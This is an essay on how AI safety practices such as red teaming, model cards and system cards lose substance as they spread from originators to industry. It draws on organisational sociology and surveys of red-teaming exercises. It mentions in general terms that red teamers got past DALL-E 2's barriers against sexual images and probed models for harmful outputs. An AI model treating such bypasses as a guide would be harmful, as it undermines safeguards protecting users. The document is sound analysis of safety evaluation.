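# How AI safety practices degrade as they spread from experts to industry standard

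## What it means for a safety practice to lose substance as it spreads

Red teaming, model cards, dangerous-capability evaluations and responsible scaling policies are now common practices among companies that build large AI models. Companies use them to find out what can go wrong with a model, report it, and decide what to do about it. A few specialists devised each practice for a specific purpose. Other companies then copied them, governments asked for them in voluntary pledges, and legislators wrote versions of them into law.

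In red teaming, people or automated tools act as adversaries and try to make a system fail before anyone else does. The method came to AI from the military and from computer security, where hired attackers try to break into their client's network.

A model card is a short, structured document that describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed the format in 2019. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models now publish a much longer safety report, called a system card, with each major release.

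A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to judge what safeguards the model needs before release.

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published promise to add safeguards or halt once a model's capabilities cross a stated threshold. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and such documents are now generally called "safety frameworks."

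Originators, the people who first devise and use a practice, know what it is for and usually have the skill, access and time to do it properly. Adopters take it up later, by choice, under pressure or because a law requires it. They may copy the name, the template and the paperwork but leave out the substance of the practice, meaning the parts that make it effective. How often this happens is an empirical question, and sociologists were studying it in schools, hospitals and city governments decades before chatbot red-teaming began.

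### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written policies) from what its staff actually do. They argued that organisations build formal structure to gain legitimacy, and not only, as earlier theory held, to coordinate work efficiently. Public opinion, the professions, the law and the courts treat certain structures as marks of a proper organisation, so an organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structures work. Meyer and Rowan called such structures myths, meaning that people take their value for granted and do not look at results.

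A general rule may not fit the work it governs, as when a mandated curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in the room. If managers enforce the rule strictly, the work suffers, and if they inspect closely, they create a public record of their own failures. The stable solution is to let the formal structure diverge from the actual work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and stop checking what they do. They keep goals vague and count categories instead of outcomes: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees help sustain this because they find it easier to accept a credential at face value than to examine what is behind it.

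Decoupling need not involve fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good overall. They also expected it to be strongest where output is hard to appraise. A manufacturer whose customers can test the product can rely less on ceremony than a school can. AI safety work is much more like the school's. If a model causes no catastrophe in its first year, nobody can easily tell whether safety testing prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

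"Decoupling" in this sense covers two failures that Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. The first is a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not follow its own rule. The second is a gap between means and ends, where it follows the rule but the rule does not serve its purpose. Suppose a developer's policy requires a test for weapons-related knowledge before every release. Releasing a model untested would be the first failure. Always running the test, but giving the tester only one afternoon and a list of stock questions, would be the second, because the developer would learn almost nothing about the danger.

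Bromley and Powell tied the distinction to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring their conduct into line with their policies. That pressure makes plain non-compliance harder, but it does much less about a policy that was poorly suited to its goal from the start. An inspector can spot a skipped test from the records alone, but spotting a useless test requires independent knowledge of what a good one would have found, and in AI safety that knowledge is often missing.

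### Why organisations copy one another

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become so alike, and named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state or anyone else an organisation depends on, and it can be circular when a law adopts the leading companies' own practice as its standard. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works copy others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in the same places, read the same papers and carry their methods from job to job. All three pressures are strong in frontier AI because there are few companies, the science is unsettled and staff move between rivals.

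Economists explain the spread of a practice without appealing to legitimacy. *Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) summarises their view that each firm watches earlier adopters and infers that they know something about the practice's value. After enough adoptions, a firm may sensibly ignore its own doubts and follow the rest, and this happens fastest when the first adopters have high status. Fresh bad news can reverse this kind of copying, whereas on the sociologists' account a practice that has become a mark of respectability tends to stay. Economists also expect that the firms left with a practice that does not suit them will mostly be pioneers, who adopt when little is known, while sociologists expect them to be mostly latecomers, who adopt because they must be seen to.

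A company can gain admiration by copying a popular practice even when the practice does not improve its performance. Staw and Epstein (2000) found that companies linked with popular management techniques were more admired than others but did not perform better.

### Early and late adopters

The first classic test concerns American city government. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities replaced patronage, in which politicians gave jobs to supporters, with civil service rules that filled posts by examination and protected staff from dismissal. Some states required the change, while others left it to the cities. In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this difference to study why cities adopted the rules. They reasoned that if cities adopted them to solve a problem, the characteristics that cause the problem should predict which cities adopted them.

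Civil service rules spread quickly among cities where the state required them and slowly elsewhere. Where the state did not require them, a city's own characteristics predicted adoption early on but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the rules for their practical effects, while the late ones did so to look like modern cities.

That conclusion is weaker than its fame suggests. The study inferred motives from a statistical pattern that faded over time, and it did not measure whether the rules worked worse in the late cities. Other research explains the history differently. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, an analysis of 252 cities from 1900 to 1940, found that when and where reform came depended largely on traits of the state and the city, including city size, the share of foreign-born residents and how the city ran its elections. Those years cover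 much of the period when, on the first study's account, such traits should have stopped mattering. Anzia and Trounstine, in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, point to organised city employees, who pushed for job protection wherever they had the political strength.

The reform could also improve public services. Aneja and Xu (2023) studied the federal version, the Pendleton Act, using postal records from more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905. As the Act's protections reached more post offices, delivery errors fell and productivity rose. A city that adopted civil service rules purely for show might still have been better run as a result, so an adopter's poor motives are not evidence that the practice lacks substance.

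The second test, *Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997), used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to examine what adopters did with a practice and what they got from it. The practice was total quality management, a programme of customer focus, continuous improvement and teamwork that hospitals borrowed from industry. According to AcaWiki's summary, the paper hypothesised that later adopters would follow the standard pattern more closely. It also predicted that ties to other adopters would make early hospitals less conformist, because they could learn from each other, and late hospitals more conformist, because they would feel only the pressure to conform. Greater conformity was expected to bring more legitimacy and less efficiency.

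The results strongly supported the theory. Hospitals that adopted the programme early tailored it to their needs and became more efficient, while late adopters took the standard form and gained standing. This is better evidence than the civil service study because it covers the form of the practice and its consequences as well as the date of adoption. However, the hospitals chose when to adopt, and those that waited may have differed in ways that also made them less efficient. The findings also concern efficiency, which is quite different from safety.

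A practice that has lost substance can also regain some of it. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Robert David and David Strang in which quality management, after a ceremonial phase, moved back towards its technical foundations in the middle and late 1990s.

### Audits and measures

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking, which seems the natural remedy for decoupling, can itself become decoupled. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to many other areas, including hospitals and universities. Auditors can seldom observe good teaching or good medicine directly, so they examine the organisation's own system of control. The organisation responds by building systems that leave records, the auditors verify the records, and everyone is reassured. The work either carries on as before or shifts towards whatever can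 be recorded. When a scandal shows that an audit missed something, people usually demand more auditing.

The main criticism of the book concerns its evidence. Power argued largely from British examples and did not measure whether audited organisations did better or worse than others. He also used "audit" broadly enough to include inspection, evaluation and performance measurement, which need not share the same faults. And if a clean audit gives false comfort while a failed one only increases demand for more audits, it is hard to see what result would count against his thesis. The thesis is most useful as a description of one way that checking fails. Researchers can find out whether a given audit fails in that way by changing how the auditors work and measuring what happens.

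Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer that trains its model on the questions in a public safety test will raise the model's score but may not make the model safer.

### Two things that look like decay

Adopters almost always change a practice, and many of the changes are sensible. Ansari and colleagues argued that changes are needed because a practice from elsewhere rarely fits the adopter's technology, culture and internal politics. They described the changes along two dimensions. Fidelity is how closely the new version resembles the previous one in kind, and extensiveness is how much of the practice the adopter implements. Together they give four patterns, shown here with invented examples from red teaming.

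| Pattern | Fidelity | Extensiveness | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and true | High | High | Expert attackers spend weeks on every major release |
| Low-dosage | High | Low | The same experts get two days with one model |
| Tailored | Low | High | A maker of medical chatbots has nurses attack all its products, using cases from the ward |
| Distant | Low | Low | An engineer runs a downloaded list of hostile questions once |

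How faithfully an organisation copies a practice doesn't show how well the practice works. Ansari and colleagues mention organisations that adopted policies word for word, including the typing errors, which suggests they copied without thinking. Adopters can also get more from a practice than its originators. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a method for reducing defects, but General Electric made far more of it because it had already built compatible systems. In the hospital study, the programmes that departed from the standard form were the ones that gained in efficiency. Some adaptations do strip a practice of its substance, as when managers change it to serve their own position in the firm. An adaptation is good if the altered version still does the job, which can't be determined by comparing it with the original document.

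A practice can also seem to lose substance when the average falls only because weaker companies have joined. Suppose companies are scored from 0 to 100 on how well they carry out a practice. Four originators score 80 each, so the average is 80. Eight adopters then join and score 20 each. The average across all twelve is now (320 + 160) / 12 = 40, half what it was, even though no company got worse at the practice.

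If the eight newcomers did nothing before, they scored zero, and the average across all twelve companies was 320 ÷ 12, or about 27. Including them from the start, the average rose from 27 to 40 as the practice spread. The same facts show a collapse or an improvement depending on whether the starting average includes the newcomers. Detecting real decay requires following the same companies over time. If the originators had slipped from 80 to 60 as the others joined, the new average would be 33 instead of 40, and someone looking only at averages would hardly notice that the originators' scores had fallen by a quarter.

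A change in who is counted can still do damage. When only the four originators used the practice, a customer or regulator could take its name to mean work worth 80. Now the same name covers work worth 20, and anyone who still trusts it as much as before will take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A surgical checklist presents a related puzzle, since its striking early results did not reappear after a whole health system adopted it.

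### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to tell real loss from its lookalikes, whether the practice is a model card or a test of a bank's defences.

1. What was the practice for? Without a stated purpose nobody can say whether a change is an adaptation or a loss. Purposes also shift: a document that its authors meant for engineers choosing a model may end up serving mainly the press and the regulator.

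2. Who does it, with what access and time? This is the dose. It is the easiest thing to cut, because the published report can look much the same after two days' work as after two months'.

3. Which decision depends on it? A test that can delay a release gives people a reason to do it well, and also a reason to lean on the tester. If the release date is fixed whatever the test finds, the test can only inform.

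4. What would count as failing? Meyer and Rowan found vague goals wherever structure and work had drifted apart, and a practice that no result could fail is a strong candidate for ceremony. The answer has to exist before the results do.

5. Who checks? It matters whether the checker is independent, who pays, and whether the checker looks at the work or only at the records of it. A check of records can show that a company followed its policy. Someone has to repeat part of the work, or compare it with what later happened, to learn whether the policy was any use.

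## Red teaming, from expert attack to standard test

### Military and computer-security origins

The "red" in red teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, where the red team played the Soviet Union. After American intelligence failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and made further mistakes over Iraq, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions during planning.

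The National Security Agency took red teaming into computing in the 1980s, when it had independent teams simulate attacks on classified systems to find weaknesses that needed repair. Such an exercise tests people as well as machines. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), it aims to show whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack.

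When AI researchers adopted the term "red teaming", they kept the attacker but dropped the test of the defenders. A language model on its own has no security staff who could notice an intruder. Testers try to make a model produce something harmful, and the developer then changes the model or the filters around it.

### The first tests of language models

Two leading developers approached AI red teaming quite differently in 2022, and one of them used amateurs. The practice therefore did not begin as one expert method that later companies diluted.

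For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each tester talked with a chatbot and tried to make it say harmful things. The chatbot offered two replies at every turn, and the tester picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a second model on those choices to score replies for harmfulness, then used the scores to build safer chatbots.

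The testers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safety measures and some without. Only the models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer, became harder to attack as they got bigger.

Follow-up was good, since the findings went straight into safer models, but the testers' expertise was the weak point. The researchers did not know whether a tester who asked about weapons could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a single template to finish more tasks, because Mechanical Turk paid by the task. Nobody in the crowd tested whether the models would write harmful code, although the training data included code. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that the crowd had missed. Reviewers who rated a sample of 1,000 attacks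 also disagreed about what counted as success, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

OpenAI had chosen outside testers for their expertise since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For GPT-4, it engaged more than 50 experts to test early versions of the model, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It began recruiting them in August 2022, the month the model finished training. The priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, all of which later got their own dangerous-capability evaluations. Testing went on for at least six months before the release in March 2023. OpenAI did not call the testing comprehensive, and warned that its safeguards were still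 brittle in places.

In a September 2022 policy memo, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which has the same title as the study, Anthropic urged developers to use red teaming regularly. It also admitted that the field had no shared norms or technical standards for doing so.

### A pledge, a hacker convention and a presidential order

Red teaming entered government policy in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to red-team their new models. Anthropic had supported including this commitment, according to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later.

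The companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime that would draw on independent experts for every major release within scope. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, models' use of tools, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination. This range was wider than Anthropic's crowd had covered, and it called for more skill. But the text gave no quantities, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody could tell from it how much red teaming would be enough.

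That August, DEF CON, a large hacker convention, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise. Each visitor did one timed task. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowd testers, at DEF CON and in Anthropic's study, spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, people went for the harms that were easiest to provoke, and the harder ones may have gone untested. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, still values such events because they bring in a broader range of testers and teach the public how models behave.

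President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It uses the term "red-teaming" eight times and defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order directed federal agencies to write guidelines. Feffer and colleagues noted that its definition left open which risks red teaming could be expected to catch, who besides the developers should take part, what resources they needed and how to report the results. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) dates the order's repeal to January 20, 2025. The companies' pledges to the White House stayed in place.

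| Version | Purpose | Testers | Time | Access | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | See how an organisation detects and resists attack | Skilled hackers | Varies; sometimes long operations | Whatever the attackers can gain | Repair the defences |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Find and reduce harmful outputs | 324 crowdworkers | Under an hour per set of five conversations; repeats allowed | Chat with research models | Attacks became training data |
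| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Understand a new model's risks before release | More than 50 chosen experts | Six to seven months | Early versions of the model | Safeguards, then release |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Test chatbots in public | Convention visitors | One short task each | Remote access to the models | Specific findings withheld at first |
| White House pledge, 2023 | Check new models for listed dangers | Company staff and independent experts | Unspecified | Unspecified | Report on the testing; no pass mark |
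| Executive order, 2023 | Find flaws and vulnerabilities | Usually dedicated red teams | Unspecified | Often in collaboration with developers | Agencies to write guidelines |

The two official versions kept the purpose of red teaming and the call for skilled testers. Neither set a minimum for time or access, the two elements that burden a developer most.

### What companies did in practice

Feffer and colleagues examined whether red teaming was a well-defined practice. They compared six exercises, including the GPT-4 testing, Anthropic's crowd study and DEF CON, and reviewed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their purpose (which was often vague), the version of the system under test, the testers and their resources, and what the developer did with the results. The papers varied as much. In 69 of them, researchers looked only at harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate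 speech, and in 19 only at harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private data.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They feared that a company could announce it had red-teamed a model without disclosing anything it had found or fixed. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six cases, and in none did the developer decide against release. Releasing a model can be reasonable once its faults are fixed, but the companies published so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't judge whether the fixes were good enough. Inside teams may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, and outside teams often have no power to block it.

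In all six cases the survey compared, red teaming did expose harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. The comparison also relied on what companies chose to publish, and they may do better work in private. Still, some of the companies that asked NIST, the US standards agency, for concrete guidance had long experience of red teaming, which suggests that even experienced companies were confused.

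Published reports seldom describe how a red team fits into its company. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They worked for technology companies, outside contractors or universities, or on government projects, and more than half had less than a year of experience. Testing usually began after the developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. One contractor recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

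Regulation shaped much of the work. An expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether a chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, each tester had a set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant, which she expected to be enough to keep regulators away. Tests like these reveal almost nothing about other ways a product might hurt someone, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

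Some teams went beyond the minimum. When people testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, its developers arranged for human counsellors to step in. The study shows how compliance can take over a red team's work, but not how often this happens, because the sample is small and the interviewees were found through social networks and personal referrals. Chinese rules on forbidden content also have no close equivalent in the United States. Without an earlier period for comparison, the study can't show whether the same teams once did better.

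Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments in the White House pledge into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

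The average score for red teaming was only 35%. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red teaming and eight of external red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had covered all the dangers on the list. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero on all three items.

By the published item scores, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 earned 57% of the available red-teaming points, and the eight that signed in September earned 21%. The average fell from 57% to 35% entirely because more companies were added. Some of the later signers had less to test because they were not mainly developers of advanced models, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean they signed for appearances.

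The scores measure disclosure, so a company can get a zero for work it did but didn't disclose. They also don't measure how well the work was done. A company that gave outside experts a weekend would earn the same point for external red teaming as one that gave them six months.

### A borrowed word

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of borrowing respected terms from safety engineering, such as "red-teaming", and redefining them in ways that "hollow out" the methods behind them. Safety engineers judge a system in a particular use, against a stated level of acceptable risk. AI red teamers usually probe a general-purpose model for bad outputs without a particular use in mind, so their results can't show that the model is safe enough for any specific job. Khlaaf and Myers West think "stress-testing" would be a more accurate name. They worry most about the armed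 forces, where an official who hears a familiar term may approve a system that has passed only the weaker test.

For Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming is an exercise in critical thinking, and they believe AI developers have lost that. They think it should start before anyone writes code, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, because testing a finished model comes too late for that. They complain that computer security had already narrowed red teaming to attacking systems before AI companies took it up. Khlaaf and Myers West hold up that security exercise as the standard, but Majumdar and colleagues consider it a reduced version of the original.

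The counterargument is that existing terms need broader meanings when applied to a new technology. After a workshop with people from companies, universities and government, CSET reported that computer security terms don't fit AI systems perfectly and that some ambiguity is natural while the practice develops. Some practitioners go further and say that red teaming now includes safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker.

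A change in the meaning of "red teaming" would be harmless if everyone knew about it, but many people do not. CSET warned that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does, and that people often hear "red-teamed" as a guarantee. More testing would not remove the problem. Spelda and Stritecky explain that a general-purpose model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so good test results support only a prediction about how it will behave later. In their view, security practices built on red teaming have nonetheless helped make companies' safety claims acceptable to the public.

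Treating red teaming as proof of safety can also make it less useful. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2000 warning from two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, that people who mistake red teaming for an audit may share less about their weaknesses.

### What automation gains and loses

Testing by hand is slow and expensive, and researchers were already using language models to attack other language models in 2022. The largest group of papers in the Feffer survey, 42 of the 104, described human-style probing with help from AI. By July 2026 researchers were publishing on large-scale automated red teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, relies on self-play, which trains models by having them compete with one another.

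A program can try far more attacks than a team of people and repeat them on every new version of a model. It can also preserve what experts have learned. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns its outside testers' findings into automated tests that check whether later models fail in the same way. Without these tests, a fault that an expert found and the company fixed could return unnoticed in the next release.

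Automated red teaming loses human judgement about what counts as harm. An automated test usually needs another program to flag harmful replies, and that program can detect only the kinds of harm covered by its training data or instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that some automated red teams relied on classifiers trained on older collections of offensive chatbot replies, which covered only certain kinds of offence. Eleven of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called the tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews predate the tools of 2026, and better models may have fixed some of these problems.

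Tests built from past findings mostly show whether old failures have come back, and better models do not change that. Ahmad and colleagues consider human experts most valuable where a model has new abilities and no reliable test exists yet. When OpenAI added speech to GPT-4o, for example, red teamers found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a failure few people would have thought to put on a checklist.

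### Deeper access for some testers

Some outside testers now have a stronger position than the experts who examined GPT-4. No government had an AI safety institute when that model came out. By the end of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to examine their models directly and assess the risks. Its staff answered to the government, not the developer, and did not depend on an invitation to join a particular red team. Government institutes have also supplied tools such as Inspect, software for evaluating language models. The UK's AI Security Institute released it in May 2024, and *GPT-Red* cited it two years later.

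OpenAI has also become more deliberate about which version of a model it gives testers. Ahmad and colleagues set out four levels of access, from an early model with no safeguards to the finished product. Testers who attack an early model can learn what it might do if its safeguards failed, though these models are often awkward to use and may not show their full abilities. Testers who attack the finished product can learn whether the safeguards hold, but only after the public has started using it. OpenAI also had scientists assess how well the o1 models could design biological experiments, which few crowdworkers could have judged well.

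Outside testing has also changed products. Before OpenAI released DALL-E 2, testers found a way around its barriers against sexual images, and the company strengthened those barriers. The testers reported their findings while OpenAI could still act on them, but many of the people interviewed in China could not count on findings arriving in time.

Few companies have accepted government testing of this kind. Of the 16 that signed the White House pledge, Wang and colleagues found agreements for direct government access at only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies were also the only ones that could show they had tested for every danger on the list.

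## Model cards and system cards

Most of what outsiders know about how a company tested its AI model comes from a document the company wrote. For the most advanced models, this is the system card, which can run to more than a hundred pages. The system card grew out of the model card, a one- to two-page record meant for simpler models and different readers.

### The original card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released model come with a model card. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference the following January. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis software made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a problem discovered only after companies had put the software to use. AI developers supplied almost nothing like the datasheets that makers of electronic components used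 to show how a part performed under different conditions.

The card has nine sections. "Model details" gives basic facts such as who built the model, when, and what type it is. "Intended use" names the uses the model is meant for and those for which it is unsuitable. "Factors" lists whatever might change the model's performance, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph, the camera, or the lighting. The other six sections cover the measures of performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

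The results section takes the most work. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men who worked in the factories.

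A test can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose testers run a face classifier on 100 people from each of four groups, and it misclassifies 2 young men, 18 older men, 18 young women and 2 older women. The error rate is 10% for men, women, young people and older people. Testers have to break down the results by age and sex together to see that the error rate for older men and young women is nine times as high as for everyone else.

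One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits labelled by apparent age and gender, and reported four kinds of error rate, all between 0.04 and 0.14 at the chosen setting. When the program detected a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles on men's faces than on women's. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program suited uses such as picking out "fun moments" from a photo album, but might not suit a diverse audience. In the card, they ruled out using it to read emotions and admitted that the test did not cover race or skin type.

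"Model Cards for Model Reporting" listed seven kinds of reader, from software developers to policymakers and people affected by a model's output. Most of these readers would use a card to decide whether a particular model suited a particular job. The card set no minimum standard for releasing a model. The developer was supposed to make that decision beforehand, after carefully reviewing the benefits and risks.

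Some of the format's later problems were present from the start. Mitchell and colleagues let developers withhold proprietary details, including details of the training data. They warned that a card could be no more reliable than its writer, and they doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They therefore also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

### Mass adoption on Hugging Face

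Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models, made the model card its standard form of documentation and gave its users a template. By October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, and the number was doubling every 22 weeks. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for only 32,111 of them, or 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The researchers then searched the cards for keywords that mark the standard sections.

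| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had built a model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed, which is what someone choosing a model most needs to know. Those who reported test results tended to give a single score for the whole test set rather than the breakdown by group that was the most distinctive part of the original proposal. A keyword search can miss a limitation mentioned under another heading, and it doesn't measure how careful a section is. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use.

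Software wrote some of the sections. Of the 639 cards that covered environmental impact, 542 used the exact wording of a template from Hugging Face's automatic model-building tools. Liang and colleagues welcomed these tools because they also tracked the carbon emissions from training. Software can fill in this section properly because it can record emissions as the model trains, but it can't produce a list of the model's failures the same way.

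Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with sections on evaluation and limitations fell. Developers may have become less likely to include those two sections, or newcomers who often left them out may have lowered the average. The site doubled in size about every five months, and the study compared newer cards with older ones without following the same developers.

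Later samples look better, at least for technical information. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 33% of the site's pre-trained language models had no card, a smaller share than earlier studies had found across all types of model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from a deliberately varied set of models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it required, but only about 60% named uses to avoid. Because the models were chosen for variety, these figures can't be compared directly with a count of everything on the site.

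### What the cards were worth to users

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked every card by hand against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. About 80% of the cards lacked details of the model and its training, and 74% had nothing on evaluation. Information on bias, risks and limitations was missing from 96%, and information on uses to avoid from 99%. For 23% of the models, a user could not work out which output meant "positive" and which "negative".

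Most of those 500 models have hardly any users. The top 100 received more than 99.99% of the downloads for models of this kind, and the more popular models generally had fuller cards. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the documentation of models people rely on, though they fairly represent what people upload.

The study's best-known figure, that 88% of authors overstated their models' performance, excludes the roughly 60% of models that came with no score. For the rest, Kadasi and colleagues compared the score on the card with the model's score on three public datasets, which the author had not necessarily used. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar text, so a lower score doesn't show that the author was dishonest or even mistaken.

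The scores published on the model cards poorly predicted performance on new material. They averaged 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the models averaged only 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers collected and four undergraduates labelled. Hardly any of the cards specified the test data, so a user could not have anticipated the drop or repeated the original test. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for cards to specify the test data and explain why it was chosen.

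Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers measured how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models without new cards. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group, but Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the cards went up, which may have hidden an effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group.

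Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence that the cards worked. A good card should discourage the wrong users as well as attract the right ones, and the study did not measure whether anyone chose a more suitable model. Forty minutes is also enough time to write up what someone already knows about a model but not to test it on new groups of people, so the experiment improved the documents without adding to the evidence behind them.

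### From model card to system card

Developers of the most capable models instead expanded the format into long system cards, which cover the filters, usage rules and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, was about 120.

System cards differ from model cards in purpose as well as length. In a system card, a developer explains what could go wrong with a new model and why it judged the model safe enough to release. Safety researchers, journalists and officials read it to judge the developer. Engineers deciding whether the model suits a particular job can still find useful material in it, but they are no longer the main readers. The developer has usually decided to release the model before anyone outside the company reads the card.

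Some of that change is sensible adaptation. A smile detector does one job, so a table of error rates by age and sex covers most of what a buyer needs to know. A general-purpose model writes software, discusses illnesses and operates other programs, and it has too many uses to list, let alone test on every group of users. It may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the nine sections of the 2018 model card were not designed for reporting that danger.

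Some companies released models without a card and published one weeks later or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a card. It described the release as experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. Google had promised in the 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on significant new models, but the pledge set no deadline. xAI, which had not signed the pledge, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

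Researchers and later customers can still read a late card, but it can't help anybody who has to decide in the first weeks whether to trust the model. A company that can publish its results after release also has less reason to finish the tests beforehand.

### What the longest cards contain

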